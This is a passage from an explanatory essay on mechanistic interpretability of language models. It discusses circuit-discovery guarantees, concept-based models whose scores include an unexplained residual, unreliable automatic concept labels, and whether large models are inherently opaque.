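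An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest possible. A 14-node circuit that closes quotation marks would explain the output almost as well as a 12-node one. Researchers are looking for methods with some assurance, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents one that discovers circuits automatically "with provable guarantees".

The proofs show how hard it is to find a circuit, but not whether a small one exists. If a model spreads some behaviour over millions of neurons, even a perfect search would only confirm that no short explanation in terms of neurons exists.

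### Language models built from concepts

Barbiero and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and interpretability to how people design models. They propose language models that first score the text on named concepts, then calculate the next token's score as a weighted sum of those scores. They write in the abstract of their June 2026 paper that such models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability".

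Their results are more qualified. They trained small models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. A model that used only the concepts had a perplexity more than ten times as high as the opaque model's. To close most of the gap, they had to add a second part, the residual, which can use anything in the text:

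score = weighted sum of concepts + residual.

Suppose the concepts give "cat" a score of 2.4 and "dog" 2.0, while the residual adds 0.1 to "cat" and 0.9 to "dog". The totals are 2.5 for "cat" and 2.9 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". The concepts explain why "cat" was a good candidate, but "dog" scored higher because of the residual, which has no explanation. The residual plays much the same role as the error nodes in an attribution graph.

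The design has advantages over error nodes. Barbiero and colleagues train the concept part as if the residual didn't exist, so the residual can't take over what the concepts could have learned. They also train the model so that changing a concept has the same effect on the score with or without the residual. In their tests, switching on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of related words, compared with switching the group off.

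They also examined Steerling-8B, the largest model of this kind available, which has about 33,000 concepts with human labels and another 101,000 without. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones. The researchers concede that even 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect, but the predictions got worse when they allowed only 16.

Even a short list of concepts helps only if the names mean what the reader thinks they mean. Developers often use other AI models to label concepts automatically. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on images with increasing amounts of red and found that they often ranked the images wrongly. For two of the models, the order of a pair of images could change which one they judged redder. A reader told that the concept "red" had raised a score could be misled even if the arithmetic was right.

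### Out of reach, or a matter of design

Some researchers think that fully explaining large models in terms of their parts is the wrong goal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue this in their 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Gao and colleagues, who work on such explanations, concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

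The main argument for this position is that a language model has absorbed a vast number of separate facts and habits from its training data, and there may be no short description of them. Similarly, no short summary of a telephone directory with a million entries would let someone recover every number. If so, large models are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, and better tools won't change that, because the limit is how much a person can take in.

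This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single output. One line of the directory explains why it gives a particular number for a particular name, even though nobody can memorise the whole directory. Humphreys's definition covers only the relevant elements, and Greif notes that relevance depends on what a person wants to know. In the example about the capital of Texas, a few groups of features, drawn from 30 million features, covered the main steps.

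A single output can still depend on very many small effects, none of which matters much alone. Such effects also weakened the short proofs about tiny transformers. The error nodes may contain many of these effects, or they may contain concepts that a larger set of features would pick up. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger substitutes had smaller errors, which is some evidence for the second possibility, but the gains diminished as the number of features grew.

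If opacity is a matter of design, someone should eventually be able to build a competitive model without a large unexplained part. So far every approach to making models more readable has involved a trade-off. Sparse models need far more computing power, concept models need a residual, and attribution graphs leave errors and attention unexplained. These are early attempts, mostly on small models, so they don't show that such trade-offs are unavoidable. Barbiero and colleagues have shown only that a residual can restore most of the lost accuracy, which could be true whether or not opacity is a matter of design.

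An explanation can be complete even if the model has a residual. Suppose the concepts give "cat" a lead of at least 3 points over every other word, and the design prevents the residual from changing the gap between any two words by more than 1 point. The concepts then fully explain why "cat" has the highest score, because the residual could not have moved another word ahead of it. A developer could impose such a limit and report, for each output, whether the lead exceeded it. A tighter limit would give more outputs a complete explanation, but would probably make the model less accurate.
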